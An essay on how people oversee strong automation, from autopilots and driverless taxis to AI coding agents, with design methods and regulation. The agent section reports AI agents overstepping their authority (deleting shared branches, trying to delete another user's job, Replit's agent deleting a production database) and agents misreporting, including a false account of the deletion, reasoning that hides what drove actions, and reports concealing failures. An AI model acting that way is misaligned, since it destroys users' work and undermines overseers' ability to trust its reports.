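Invented numbers can illustrate how quickly such a backlog grows. Suppose ten workers each need 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they answer 20 a minute. At 15 requests a minute, hardly anyone waits. If the rate rises to 45, the backlog grows by 25 a minute. After 20 minutes, 500 cars are in the queue, and the newest will wait 25 minutes for an answer.

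Each car was therefore fairly easy to direct, but the fleet as a whole was not. Waymo's remote workers answer questions or suggest a route, while the car's software still decides how to drive. A person at the scene might have been able to move a single car, but only after reaching it through the city's stopped traffic, gaining access and taking it out of automatic control.

The other two properties, strength and silence, are less clear-cut. The cars did not overpower anyone, but they could occupy a lane or a junction without permission, a modest kind of authority that adds up across a fleet. Waymo's staff received a request from each car that needed an answer, but drivers stuck behind one could see only that it had stopped, not why or for how long.

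Waymo had introduced these confirmation requests as a precaution when it operated fewer cars. It responded to the power cut by giving the cars information about outages so that they could proceed more decisively, with fewer requests. This reduces directability problems by giving the cars more autonomy. That is probably right at a dark junction that the software can handle, but it also removes a point at which a person might have caught a mistake. Cruise's recall, by contrast, made its cars stay still in situations where they had been too ready to move.

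### What carries over from aviation

| Setting | Who supervises | Time to respond | Taking over by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner | Usually two trained pilots on board | Seconds to minutes | Usually possible, if the aircraft is still controllable |
| Infusion controller | Clinical staff beside the patient | Minutes | Close a valve and treat the patient |
| Knight Capital | Traders and technical staff | 89 minutes before trading, then mounting losses | Staff can stop the orders but cannot trade at that speed |
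| Cruise taxi | Remote staff | A few seconds | Nobody in the car |
| Waymo fleet | Remote staff shared among many cars | Depends on the queue | Only by someone who reaches the car |

Woods and Sarter's distinction between available data and observability is the idea that best fits these cases. The drug bag, Knight's emails and Cruise's camera images all contained the information someone needed. In the Cruise case, however, only the software could have used that information in time, so the problem seems to be as much a failure of machine perception as a poor display for people.

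Training is harder to carry over from aviation. An airline can teach every pilot of an aircraft type how to respond to a runaway stabiliser and test them in a simulator. Knight's staff had no comparable procedure, and the people most affected by a stalled driverless taxi are other drivers and pedestrians, who are untrained and cannot control it. Advice that depends on a skilled supervisor, such as Barshi's "proper paranoia", does not help them.

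The timing condition for aircraft also needs another term when one person supervises many machines. A pilot supervises one aircraft and can start responding as soon as something looks wrong. In a fleet, the time spent waiting for the supervisor's attention has to be added to the time to notice, understand and redirect on the right of the formula. In the power cut, this wait may have been the largest part of the total. The escalation principle applies to the whole fleet here, because the same event made all the cars need help.

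The greatest difference between aircraft and these systems is that an aircraft in flight cannot stop, so someone has to keep flying it after the automation is off. A trading firm can usually stop trading and a car can usually stop moving, so a simple off switch is much more useful for them. An off switch would have saved Knight most of its money. But stopping is safe only under certain conditions, which designers need to check. An infusion controller has to close the line when it turns off, and a fleet of driverless taxis needs somewhere to stop outside junctions.

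## AI agents that act for a user

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as files, an email account or a command line, to carry out a task over many steps. The user gives it a goal in ordinary language. The model picks an action, and other software runs it and returns the result, which the model uses to pick the next one. If a user wants to tidy a folder, a chatbot can explain how, but an agent can move and delete the files.

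In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) distinguishes agents from ordinary software, whose steps programmers write before it runs. An agent works out its steps while running, based on its goal and what it finds along the way, so nobody can check them all beforehand.

An agent's authority consists of the accounts, tools and permissions it holds. Foster distinguishes what an agent can do from what its user has authorised for a particular goal, and the two often differ. For example, a user who connects an email account so that the agent can answer one message has usually let it write to everyone in the address book.

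Observability depends on whether the user can follow a long run. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, Anthropic found that top users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it work for more than forty minutes at a time. A log may record every step, but Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that these logs are long and dense, and grow faster than people can review them.

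Directability is the user's ability to correct, pause or undo a task partway through. Typing a correction in plain words is easier than reprogramming a flight management system, but the user has to do it in time. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) notes that users have fewer chances to intervene before an agent's actions take effect if the agent continues without input at each step.

### A request to clean up old branches

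Anthropic keeps an internal log of incidents in which its agents overstepped, and *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an example adapted from it. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a software project, some kept on a programmer's own computer and others shared through a server. The agent listed the branches on the server, selected those whose names fitted a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the branches on their own computer.

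The agent's login gave it the authority to delete shared work, but the user's request did not clearly cover such deletions. Someone reading the log at the right moment might have noticed that the list came from the server, but the delete command followed two steps later. Stopping the agent after the command had run would not have restored the branches, though a colleague with a copy could have.

This resembles the mode error at Strasbourg, where the autopilot treated the crew's entry as a rate of descent instead of an angle. "Old branches" also had two possible meanings, and the agent acted on the wrong one. The A320 at least had a label showing which meaning applied. The agent could have settled the meaning by asking the user a short question.

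The log has similar cases. In one, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it might have belonged to someone else. Anthropic attributes such incidents to the model taking more initiative than the user intended. It distinguishes them from honest mistakes, such as treating a shared resource as a test copy. These mistakes are closer to those of Norbert Wiener's literal-minded machine, because the action would have been right if the resource had been a test copy.

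Agents can do more damage outside a developer's own offices. Mitchell and colleagues cite a 2025 news report that a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a production database, the live one a business depends on, and then gave a false account of what it had done.

### The student study

In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) gave 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech five everyday tasks to complete with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own machine. All the students had used ChatGPT, but none had used OpenClaw or a comparable agent. After each task, they rated the agent from 1 to 5 on several measures and described what seemed most confusing or risky.

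| Task | Success | Trust | Wish for the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit for a grade | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

In the email task, OpenClaw sent the message without showing it first, and all 20 students named this as the riskiest part of the task. They wanted the agent to ask first significantly more than in any other task. But they did not say that the email needed significantly more supervision overall, so they seem to have wanted a single check before sending rather than constant supervision.

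Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret". The user accepts that the agent did the job competently but regrets that it acted without asking. They contrast it with Sarter and Woods's automation surprise, which they describe as confusion about what a system did or why. The schedule task produced something closer to automation surprise, because eight students had not expected OpenClaw to save a file on the computer. One complained that it had created the file and "failed to mention" it.

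The distinction is useful because the two problems need different solutions. A clear notice about the new file would have dealt with most of the surprise, but even a clear explanation of the email after it was sent would not have satisfied students who wanted to read it first. They objected that the agent had the authority to send it and that they had no chance to change it.

The agent may not have exceeded its instructions, although Pochampally and colleagues suggest it did. The task was to write *and send* an email. One student acknowledged telling OpenClaw to send it, but still thought it should have waited for a person to review the text. OpenClaw followed its instruction, unlike the automation on the 737-300, which surprised pilots by departing from their last one. The students realised afterwards that they had delegated more than they wanted to.

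The study also cannot show that the students were reacting to irreversibility. The email scored lowest for success as well as trust, so its quality may explain some of the distrust. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, and another agent might have shown a draft of the email before sending it. The submission check was meant to be the high-stakes comparison, but the agent only identified a file, which the student could check before submitting anything. Pochampally and colleagues accept that they cannot separate these influences, and claim only that high stakes alone do not explain the reaction.

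### Whether overseeing agents erodes oversight

Lawmakers and companies often call for a human supervisor to remedy agents' mistakes. But in *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) consider the EU AI Act's oversight rules ill-suited to systems meant to run largely without people. Mitchell and colleagues raise the more basic objection that "oversight degrades the overseer".

Their argument starts with the user's workload. A person using an agent has to pursue their own goal while approving the agent's actions, judging whether each one is correct and foreseeing its consequences. Because the agent produces more than they can read, they rely on shortcuts and begin to approve actions out of habit. As in Bainbridge's irony of automation, the agent also does the work that used to keep their skills sharp, so they become less able to recognise a bad decision.

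Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers may use people's approvals to train the next version of an agent. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training will reward confident, oversimplified plans, which are harder to scrutinise. They present the full loop as a risk, not as an observed effect.

There is stronger evidence that people supervise agents poorly than that supervising agents makes them worse at supervising. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced software developers assumed that an agent would follow its stated plan and that code was correct if it passed automated tests. These shortcuts are risky, but the developers might have taken them on their first day with an agent, so the research doesn't show that their supervision got worse over time.

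Mitchell and colleagues' evidence for lasting loss of skill comes from studies of AI uses other than supervising agents. One study observed doctors who had used AI during colonoscopies. Another recorded weaker connectivity between brain regions in people who wrote essays with a language model, but weaker connectivity during the task does not show that the writer has lost an ability. Lasting loss of skill from supervising agents is plausible given what happened with earlier automation, but the claim is still an extrapolation.

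Mitchell and colleagues anticipate the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns a page for the user to assess, while an agent acts. This explains why supervising an agent is harder, but not why people couldn't learn to do it.

### What users approve and interrupt

Data from Claude Code partly supports both sides. By default, Claude Code asked for approval before running commands or changing files, but users could let it proceed without asking. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Anthropic found that new users let every action through automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9 percent of work steps compared with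 5 percent for new users.

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from checking every step to letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong. In Barshi's terms, these users have moved from *in* the loop to *on* the loop. The higher interruption rate suggests that they have not simply stopped paying attention, but it does not show that they interrupt at the right moments. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start.

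Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approved 97 percent of individual permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click without reading. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of that, because most requests are for harmless commands and a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them. OpenAI reported that its automated reviewer, which does not approve requests out of boredom, approved 99.1 percent of the actions that its coding agent referred to it on internal traffic.

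A better test is to show people a request they should refuse. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

This fall is the most direct evidence here for Mitchell and colleagues' argument, but it happened over hours rather than years. Tired testers might recover after a break, whereas people who had lost their skills would need practice. The testers were also working on someone else's project in a test environment, so they had less to lose than a programmer protecting their own code. Even the early figure of 17 percent is very low, which suggests fatigue was only part of the problem.

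Anthropic used these results to promote an automatic check that does most of the approving for the user, and made it the default for many subscribers. The check blocked 89 percent of the same dangerous commands. In a separate test, it missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. The check reduces the agent's authority by blocking some actions, but it also gives the user fewer chances to step in, and the user may also fail to notice the check's own mistakes.

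### How far the cockpit comparison goes

Pilots could in principle learn every mode of an autopilot, because its designers had written a finite list. Agents also have a few modes. Claude Code, for instance, has settings that determine whether it asks before acting, and a user who forgets which one is active could make an ordinary mode error. But within each setting there is no list of behaviours to learn, because the same request can lead to different steps depending on the files, error messages or web pages the agent encounters.

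This also makes agents harder to test. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices. Testers need to define the range of a system's possible behaviours well enough for a sample to represent the rest, though they do not need to list every one. Richard and colleagues argue that agents make this range harder to define because they choose their own sources and tools and carry memories from one session to the next.

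Silence also takes a different form in agents, which can describe their work in fluent sentences that are false. On Flight 1951, the label RETARD was accurate but hard to notice and interpret. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which models' stated reasoning did not reflect what had driven their actions, and other research in which agents' reports concealed failures. A user who carefully reads a false explanation may end up knowing less than one who looks only at the changed files.

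*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes eight weeks of failures in one working agent system. In the most worrying kind, the user received a confident, well-written report of a crisis that did not exist, even though every component had worked. Thousands of automated tests prevented none of the new kinds of failure, and the best detector was a person reading the output. This evidence comes from only one system, but it is a reason to keep human readers, even though they miss dangerous commands in a stream of requests.

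Unlike an aircraft, an agent that stops for approval can usually wait all night. The safety margin in the timing condition stops shrinking while the agent waits, so the user has to pay attention but doesn't have to react quickly. This does not help if the agent never stops to ask. Foster notes that the decisions behind a problem may be long past by the time anyone notices it.

Users can also have an agent work on a copy first. A programmer can let an agent change a duplicate database, inspect the result, and delete the copy if it is wrong, whereas a flight crew cannot try a descent on a spare aircraft. This works less well for actions that affect other people. If an agent emails a professor, the user cannot make the professor forget the message. Pausing an agent has limits too. If a user stops an agent halfway through converting a database, some records will be in the old format and some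 in the new, and the user may need the agent's help to sort them out.

### Prompts, plans, summaries and undo

Developers have several ways to keep users in control of an agent. The table shows which property each one mainly improves.

| Measure | Main improvement | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approval prompt before an action | Reduces authority, because the agent cannot take that action alone | Users approve by habit when there are many prompts |
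| Plan shown in advance | Observability of what comes next, and a chance to redirect it | The agent may depart from the plan |
| Summary of activity | Observability of what has happened | Comes after the action, and may be wrong |
| Reversible actions | Directability, because the user can undo a mistake | Cannot undo an email or a leak of private data |

In Anthropic's data, users rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presented, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. A plan shows the user the whole approach, while a single command is often hard to understand without its context. But users may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, so they would not necessarily catch 39 percent of dangerous plans. Anthropic did not repeat its planted-command test with plans.

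An agent's summary is most useful when the user can check it against something the language model did not write, such as a record of changed files kept by separate software. The eight surprised students could have learned about the new schedule file from such a record without having to approve the file. Pochampally and colleagues recommend a running log of this kind, but warn that people will ignore one with too much detail.

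A user's attention when approving an action matters less if the user can undo it later. If the server in Anthropic's example had kept deleted branches for a month, the user would have lost a few minutes to the agent's misreading. The user still has to notice the mistake within that month, so undo works best with a reliable record of changes.

These measures have different weaknesses, so it makes sense to match them to the action. An agent can search files without asking and edit a recoverable copy while recording its changes. If prompts appear only before actions such as sending a message or deleting shared data, they can be rare enough for people to read. This fits what the students wanted, and Pochampally and colleagues sketched a similar interface, but they have not tested whether it reduces regret. The developer or user also still has to decide correctly which actions are reversible.

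## Design methods and rules for automation with high authority

Designers can make strong automation safer by giving it less to do or by making it easier for people to work with. Boeing did some of each when it revised MCAS, limiting how often the function could act and describing it in the manuals. For decades, many researchers focused on how much to automate, hoping to find the best amount through experiments.

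### Levels of automation

In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed a scale of ten levels of automation. At the lowest level, a person does everything. At higher levels, the computer offers options, and at still higher ones it picks an option and carries it out unless the person vetoes it. At the highest level, the computer decides and acts alone.

Sheridan, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens later divided the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Hospital software, for example, might highlight abnormal symptoms, combine them into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment and deliver a drug through a pump. Each stage can have its own level of automation, so a doctor might still choose the treatment after a fully automatic diagnosis.

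A system has a higher *degree of automation* if it does more within a stage or takes over later stages. This definition can't rank every pair of systems. For example, software that makes a complete diagnosis does more at an early stage than software that only suggests treatments, but less at a later stage.

The levels-of-automation scale also leaves out much of what makes automation strong. MCAS sensed, decided and acted on its own both before and after Boeing raised the limit on how far it could move the stabilizer, so its level of automation stayed the same even though the change made it far more dangerous.

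### What happens when there is more automation

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation, to test whether more automation improves performance while the automation works and worsens performance when the automation fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

The experiments measured different things, such as the time people took to find a fault or the accuracy of their decisions, so the researchers converted the results into ranks. For each experiment, they calculated a correlation between the degree of automation and the result. The correlation is +1 if the result rises with every increase in automation, −1 if it falls with every increase, and 0 if there is no consistent relation. For example, an experiment with three degrees of automation has three pairs to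 compare. If performance is better with more automation in two pairs and worse in one, the correlation is (2 − 1) ÷ 3, or about 0.33.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after the automation breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness (knowing what the system is doing and what will happen next) | 11 | −0.29 |
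| Workload, as rated by participants | 12 | −0.24 |

The averages fit the lumberjack effect, although the workload figure was borderline statistically significant. Since the correlations use only ranks, they show the direction and consistency of each effect, but not its size. For example, more automation could make recovery worse in every experiment while slowing people by only a second or two.

The trade-off looked much sharper in six experiments that extended automation from analysing information to choosing an action. The correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for recovery. Onnasch and colleagues therefore advised designers who worry about recovery to keep people involved in choosing and carrying out actions. This advice is sensible, but the evidence for the −0.90 is limited because only two of the six experiments measured recovery. Both came from Onnasch and Dietrich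 Manzey, who were also among the four researchers who pooled the results.

In the experiments on recovery, the automation stopped working and people had to do the task themselves. Woods and Sarter describe a different problem, in which the automation keeps working but does the wrong thing, and the crew has to notice. This happened with MCAS and with the autothrottle on Flight 1951. It is easier to notice that a machine has stopped than that it is doing the wrong thing, so the experiments may underestimate the danger of strong, silent automation.

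### The dispute over realistic work

All but four of the pooled experiments used student participants. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the lumberjack effect on licensed nuclear power crews in a full-scale control room simulator. The crews followed realistic procedures with varying amounts of computer support. Their situation awareness improved with more automation, contrary to the lumberjack effect. Jamieson and Skraaning found none of the expected effects on workload or on how well the crews handled failures.

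Jamieson and Skraaning had doubted for some time that levels of automation were a useful design guide. They had argued that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so designers cannot deduce how people will perform in a control room from experiments on simpler tasks.

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues did not accept the new result as a fair test because the automation in the study never failed. A valve in the plant failed, but the software that guided the crews through their procedures kept working. Software that helps people manage faults should help them more when it does more, as long as it works correctly.

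They also objected to the measure of situation awareness, in which operators judged how important various plant measurements were. An operator can know that a valve is important without knowing whether it is open. The study had no measure of routine performance and only eight crews. The crews' own ratings also suggested that more automation left them further out of the loop, which fits the lumberjack effect.

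The objection about the valve is strong, but it is too broad if it implies that only a fault inside the automation counts as an automation failure. On Flight 1951, the fault was in an altimeter, and the autothrottle worked as designed. Skraaning (2024) has since planned experiments on such cases, including automation that hides a plant fault and automatic systems that work against each other. In the nuclear study, though, software helped the crews with a faulty valve, which is a much easier situation than software acting on a false reading.

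Other experiments on nuclear procedures gave a different result. Tao compared paper, electronic and computer-based emergency procedures and found that with high automation, operators performed well and had less workload, but their situation awareness was lower. Wickens and colleagues consider it an open question how far the lumberjack effect applies to real work. This is fair, because eight crews are too few to show that the effect is absent, and the studies that show it most clearly used simple tasks.

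Adaptive automation changes how much it does as the situation changes, so a designer does not have to choose one level of automation for all conditions. In a review for the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, researchers found that adaptive automation generally improved performance and operators' understanding of the automation. The more limited research on failures suggested that it also helped operators recognise and recover from them. It worked better when it followed the rules of etiquette that human crew members use with one another. But automation that changes its own level adds indirect mode changes, so it needs especially clear feedback.

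### Automation as a team player

Klaus Christoffersen and Woods argued in "How to make automated systems team players" (2002) that designers should ask how people and machines can get along, rather than which should be in control. Their two main requirements were observability and directability. A designer who follows this advice can let the automation keep its authority but must put more work into its displays and controls.

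Gary Klein, Woods and colleagues expanded this into ten challenges in 2004. Three of them are to make automation directable, to make people and machines predictable to each other, and to make a machine's status and intentions obvious. A machine should also model its partners' intentions, pick up signals of their status, help manage everyone's attention, and negotiate goals. The remaining challenges are to establish a basic agreement to work together, develop planning tools that support collaboration, and limit the effort that coordination takes.

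The basic agreement includes telling the others before dropping out of the task. The autopilot on the China Airlines 747 in 1985 did not do this, and it reached its limit without warning the crew. A simple display of its effort would have solved that problem. Negotiating goals is far harder, and no ordinary autopilot can do it. The ten challenges therefore include both research problems and features that engineers could have built decades ago, and a designer has to separate the two.

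### One row of an interdependence analysis

In 2014, Matthew Johnson and colleagues described coactive design, a method they developed from these ideas. Designers first work out how people and machines will depend on each other for each part of a task. Each dependence creates requirements for observability, predictability and directability. Woods and Sarter treat predictability as part of observability.

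The designers record this in a table called an interdependence analysis. For each part of the task, they list the abilities it requires and rate who could do it alone, who could do it unreliably, and who could help. For example, a telescope on a mountain might close its dome automatically when rain is likely. Rain can damage the mirror, but closing the dome unnecessarily wastes observing time. The table below shows one row of the analysis for this telescope, written vertically and with invented entries.

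| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | Decide whether to close the dome |
| Ability required | Tell approaching rain from harmless moisture |
| Automation does the task | Can do it alone, but unreliably, because dew on the sensor can look like rain |
| Operator helps | Can make the decision more reliable by checking a sky camera and weather radar |
| Observability | Show the sensor reading next to the camera picture and the radar |
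| Predictability | Announce "dome closes in three minutes: rain sensor" |
| Directability | Let the operator delay the closing by ten minutes or ignore that sensor until morning |

The designers would also consider the reverse arrangement, in which the operator decides and the automation helps. A sleeping operator could not close the dome, so the automation should keep the authority to close it when nobody answers. The delay button needs a limit for the same reason, and the system might refuse a delay if a second sensor also detects rain.

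This row is more useful to a programmer than a level of automation would be. The level "the computer acts unless a person vetoes it" describes the same arrangement but leaves out that the operator needs a picture of the sky to use the veto well. However, the method depends on honest ratings. An analysis based on Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond to MCAS would have contained the same mistake.

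### From research to requirements

McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues (2018), in *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide*, observe that designers of operational systems rarely use the plentiful published advice on how people and machines can work together. They wrote the guide for MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. The guide sorts the advice into ten themes, including observability, predictability and directability, and explains how to turn it into requirements for a particular system.

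The designers first interview at least three to five experienced people in each role, for about 90 minutes each. They label the statements in their notes by theme, then write requirements from them. For example, a military planner might say they want to override a computer's choice of route because a dry creek bed becomes impassable after three days of rain. That statement belongs under directability and could become a requirement that planners can mark ground as impassable and have the software calculate a new route.

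Designers can also start from a general requirement and make it specific. One general requirement is that operators can redirect the automation's tasks. McDermott and colleagues turn this into two requirements for an automated telescope. Operators must be able to change the scan pattern, and they must be able to redirect the automation if it starts to close the dome.

Some of the general requirements become easy to test once a designer adds numbers. For example, automation must direct operators' attention early enough for them to intervene effectively. If operators need 40 seconds to understand and correct a problem, even a clear alert fails this requirement if it comes 20 seconds before damage occurs.

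Other requirements conflict with some strong automation. One is that automation must not hinder operators from exceeding normal limits when they consider it necessary, but envelope protection is designed to hinder them. McDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their requirements can contradict one another, because no single system has to meet them all. Designers therefore still have to decide how much authority to give a system.

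McDermott and colleagues also tried out an evaluation based on the ten themes, using a prototype for controlling several unmanned vehicles. The prototype used plays, as NASA's ground station did. A progress bar showed what the software was working on, and operators could quickly pause or cancel a play. But when the software started a play itself, the play just appeared in a list, and operators had to investigate why it had started. Vehicles with failed sensors also carried on until an operator noticed the problem.

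### Whether these methods improve outcomes

The trial on the unmanned vehicles shows that the evaluation can detect silent behaviour before a system enters service, but not that operators perform better after designers fix it. To test that, researchers would need to compare versions of a system built with and without the method, and measure how well people recover when the automation misbehaves.

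Johnson's team at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition used coactive design in the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a US competition for disaster-response robots. The team won the simulation round in 2013 and came second in the 2015 final. These results show that the method is practical under pressure, but they are weak evidence that it caused the team's success, because the teams also differed in their robots, software and skill.

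Some of the features these methods recommend have better evidence behind them. Reviews of experiments, such as one by Bhaskara and colleagues in 2020, indicate that people can use an automated aid better and recover better from its failures when it shows its goals and reasoning. Onnasch and colleagues looked for signs that better displays weakened the lumberjack effect and found none, but they had too few experiments to detect such a benefit.

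### Misbehaviour as a top-level failure

Dekker and Woods want companies to treat misbehaviour by strong, silent, difficult-to-direct automation as a top-level failure in risk analysis, testing and safety approval. Risk analysts often start with a part, such as a sensor, and ask what happens if it breaks. Dekker and Woods want them to start with the harmful event, in which automation acts powerfully on a false model and nobody stops it in time. The analysts would then look for everything that could lead to that event, including faulty sensors, software errors, wrong entries and situations the designers never considered.

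Engineers often define "the automation" too narrowly. Dekker and Woods note that many people claimed the automation on the 737 MAX had not failed, because they counted only the control software and not its sensors, alerts and controls. If the top-level failure is an aircraft that pushes its own nose down while the pilots struggle to respond, all of those parts belong in the analysis.

Analysts would also have to examine their assumptions about the human supervisor, because a safety claim can depend heavily on them. As an invented example, suppose a function misbehaves once in 100,000 flight hours and crews fail to recover one time in a hundred. An accident would then occur about once in 10 million hours. If crews failed to recover half the time, an accident would occur about once in 200,000 hours, or 50 times as often, even though the machine would be just as reliable.

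Dekker and Woods call the solution "straightforward", which is too optimistic. They give no threshold for when a system has enough authority to need this treatment, and no acceptable rate of misbehaviour. A company could add the new heading to its risk register and fill it with the same untested assumptions. Their proposal would do most good if it obliged companies to test those assumptions on people. They also argue that the long-term risks outweigh the cost of better methods, but their evidence is the cost of accidents such as Knight Capital and the 737 MAX, not a comparison across projects.

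### What a test plan would contain

Suppose engineers design a function that descends an airliner automatically when cabin pressure falls and the crew do not respond. The function could save everyone aboard if both pilots lose consciousness. If a faulty sensor triggers it, the aircraft could descend through other traffic. A test plan for this imaginary function might look like this:

| Part of the plan | What the testers decide or measure |
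|---|---|
| Authority | How fast and how far the function can descend, whether it restarts, and how the crew can stop it |
| Ways of being wrong | A false pressure reading, mountains below, or a conflict with another automatic function |
| Symptoms | Every alarm, message and radio call that would accompany the fault |
| Participants | Ordinary airline crews who do not know which fault to expect |
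| Measurements | Time to notice, time to understand, time to redirect, and height lost |
| Pass mark | The share of crews who must recover, fixed before the test |
| Repeat tests | A new test whenever engineers increase the authority or change a sensor or display |

Cruising airliners are often 1,000 feet apart vertically. Once established, a descent of 6,000 feet a minute covers that distance in ten seconds, and few crews could notice, understand and stop an unwanted descent in that time. The engineers might therefore add a 30-second countdown before the function acts, which would give conscious pilots time to cancel it and do little harm to unconscious ones.

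Testers could use Skraaning's examples to look for ways the automation could be wrong. These also include automation that keeps operating toward its target when it has no information about a fault elsewhere. Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, suggests that lists of failure types may help testers find hazards. A list cannot cover everything, so testers should also trigger the descent without specifying a cause, but they should not rely on that test alone, as Boeing did with MCAS.

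The first failure each crew faces is the most informative, because people often miss the first failure of a reliable system and get better at detecting later ones once they expect them. In the nuclear study, all four scenarios involved a faulty valve, so the crews may have been looking for one by the end. A test that repeats similar faults mostly measures how well people perform when they expect a fault.

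Ideally, each crew would face only one surprise, but this makes testing expensive. If all eight crews in a test recover, the true failure rate could still be as high as 31 percent, at the usual 95 percent level of confidence. To show that fewer than 5 percent of crews would fail, testers need 59 crews without a single failure. To show that fewer than 1 percent would fail, they need about 300. The calculation finds the failure rate *p* at which *n* successes in a row would happen only 5 percent of the time:

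*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*

Simulator tests can expose a bad design cheaply, but they can rarely prove that crews will almost always recover. When a failure would kill hundreds of people, this uncertainty is a strong reason to limit the automation's authority as well as test its displays and controls.

### The airworthiness rule for crew equipment

Rule 25.1302 already requires some of this for large aircraft. A manufacturer must show that trained, qualified crews can safely do all the tasks connected with the equipment they use. The rule grew out of the FAA's 1996 report on crews and automated flight decks. Europe adopted it in 2007 and the United States in 2013.

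The equipment's behaviour must be "predictable and unambiguous" where it affects the operation of the aircraft, and the crew must be able to intervene in a way that suits the task. Controls and information must be usable given how urgent the task is. As far as practicable, the equipment must help the crew manage the errors they can reasonably be expected to make.

The rule covers observability and directability fairly well, but its awareness requirement is limited to the effects of the crew's own actions. Woods and Sarter worry most about actions the crew did not take, such as indirect mode changes, and for these the rule relies on its broader requirement for predictable behaviour. The rule also covers only equipment intended for the crew's use, so a manufacturer might argue that it excludes a background function without its own controls, like the original MCAS.

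Rule 25.1302 does not limit authority, but other airworthiness rules do so indirectly by requiring severe failures to be extremely rare. Under rule 25.1329, the autopilot must not create a potential hazard when the crew override it by pushing or pulling on the controls. The A300 at Nagoya, whose autopilot trimmed against the copilot's push, would have had great difficulty meeting this requirement.

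### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them. These overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for anomalies and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to ignore, override or reverse its output, and to stop the system in a safe state.

Requiring a safe state is an improvement on requiring only an off switch. The infusion controller in the heart operation would not have met this requirement, because switching it off left the drug flowing. Article 14 also requires developers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

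| Property | Rule 25.1302 | Article 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | No limit | No general limit, but oversight must match the system's risks and autonomy |
| Observability | Clear information and predictable behaviour | Overseers must be able to understand, monitor and interpret the system |
| Directability | The crew must be able to intervene in a way that suits the task | Overseers must be able to override, reverse and stop the system |
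| Main omission | Background functions may fall outside it | No requirement that people can intervene in the time available |

Article 14 directly limits a system's authority only when the system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two people must then normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For other systems, the article emphasises the ability to reject an output or stop the machine. It does not specifically require a way to correct one assumption and let the system continue, so a developer could comply by providing the kind of all-or-nothing control that Woods and Sarter criticised.

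The two rules also require different kinds of proof. Rule 25.1302 requires the manufacturer to show that trained crews can do their tasks safely. Article 14 requires developers to enable people to oversee a system, but it doesn't set a standard for how often that oversight must succeed. A developer could argue that the permission prompts in Anthropic's experiment enabled oversight, even though most of the testers approved the dangerous command.

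Article 14 does not yet apply because the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Those duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

Even then, Article 14 will leave out much of the automation that Dekker and Woods worry about. It does not apply directly to aircraft or cars, which have their own EU safety laws. Stock trading and writing software are not on the list of high-risk uses, so a coding agent that can delete a company's database would usually fall outside Article 14. The Act classifies systems mainly by their use, but the danger of strong automation depends on what it can do before anyone stops it.
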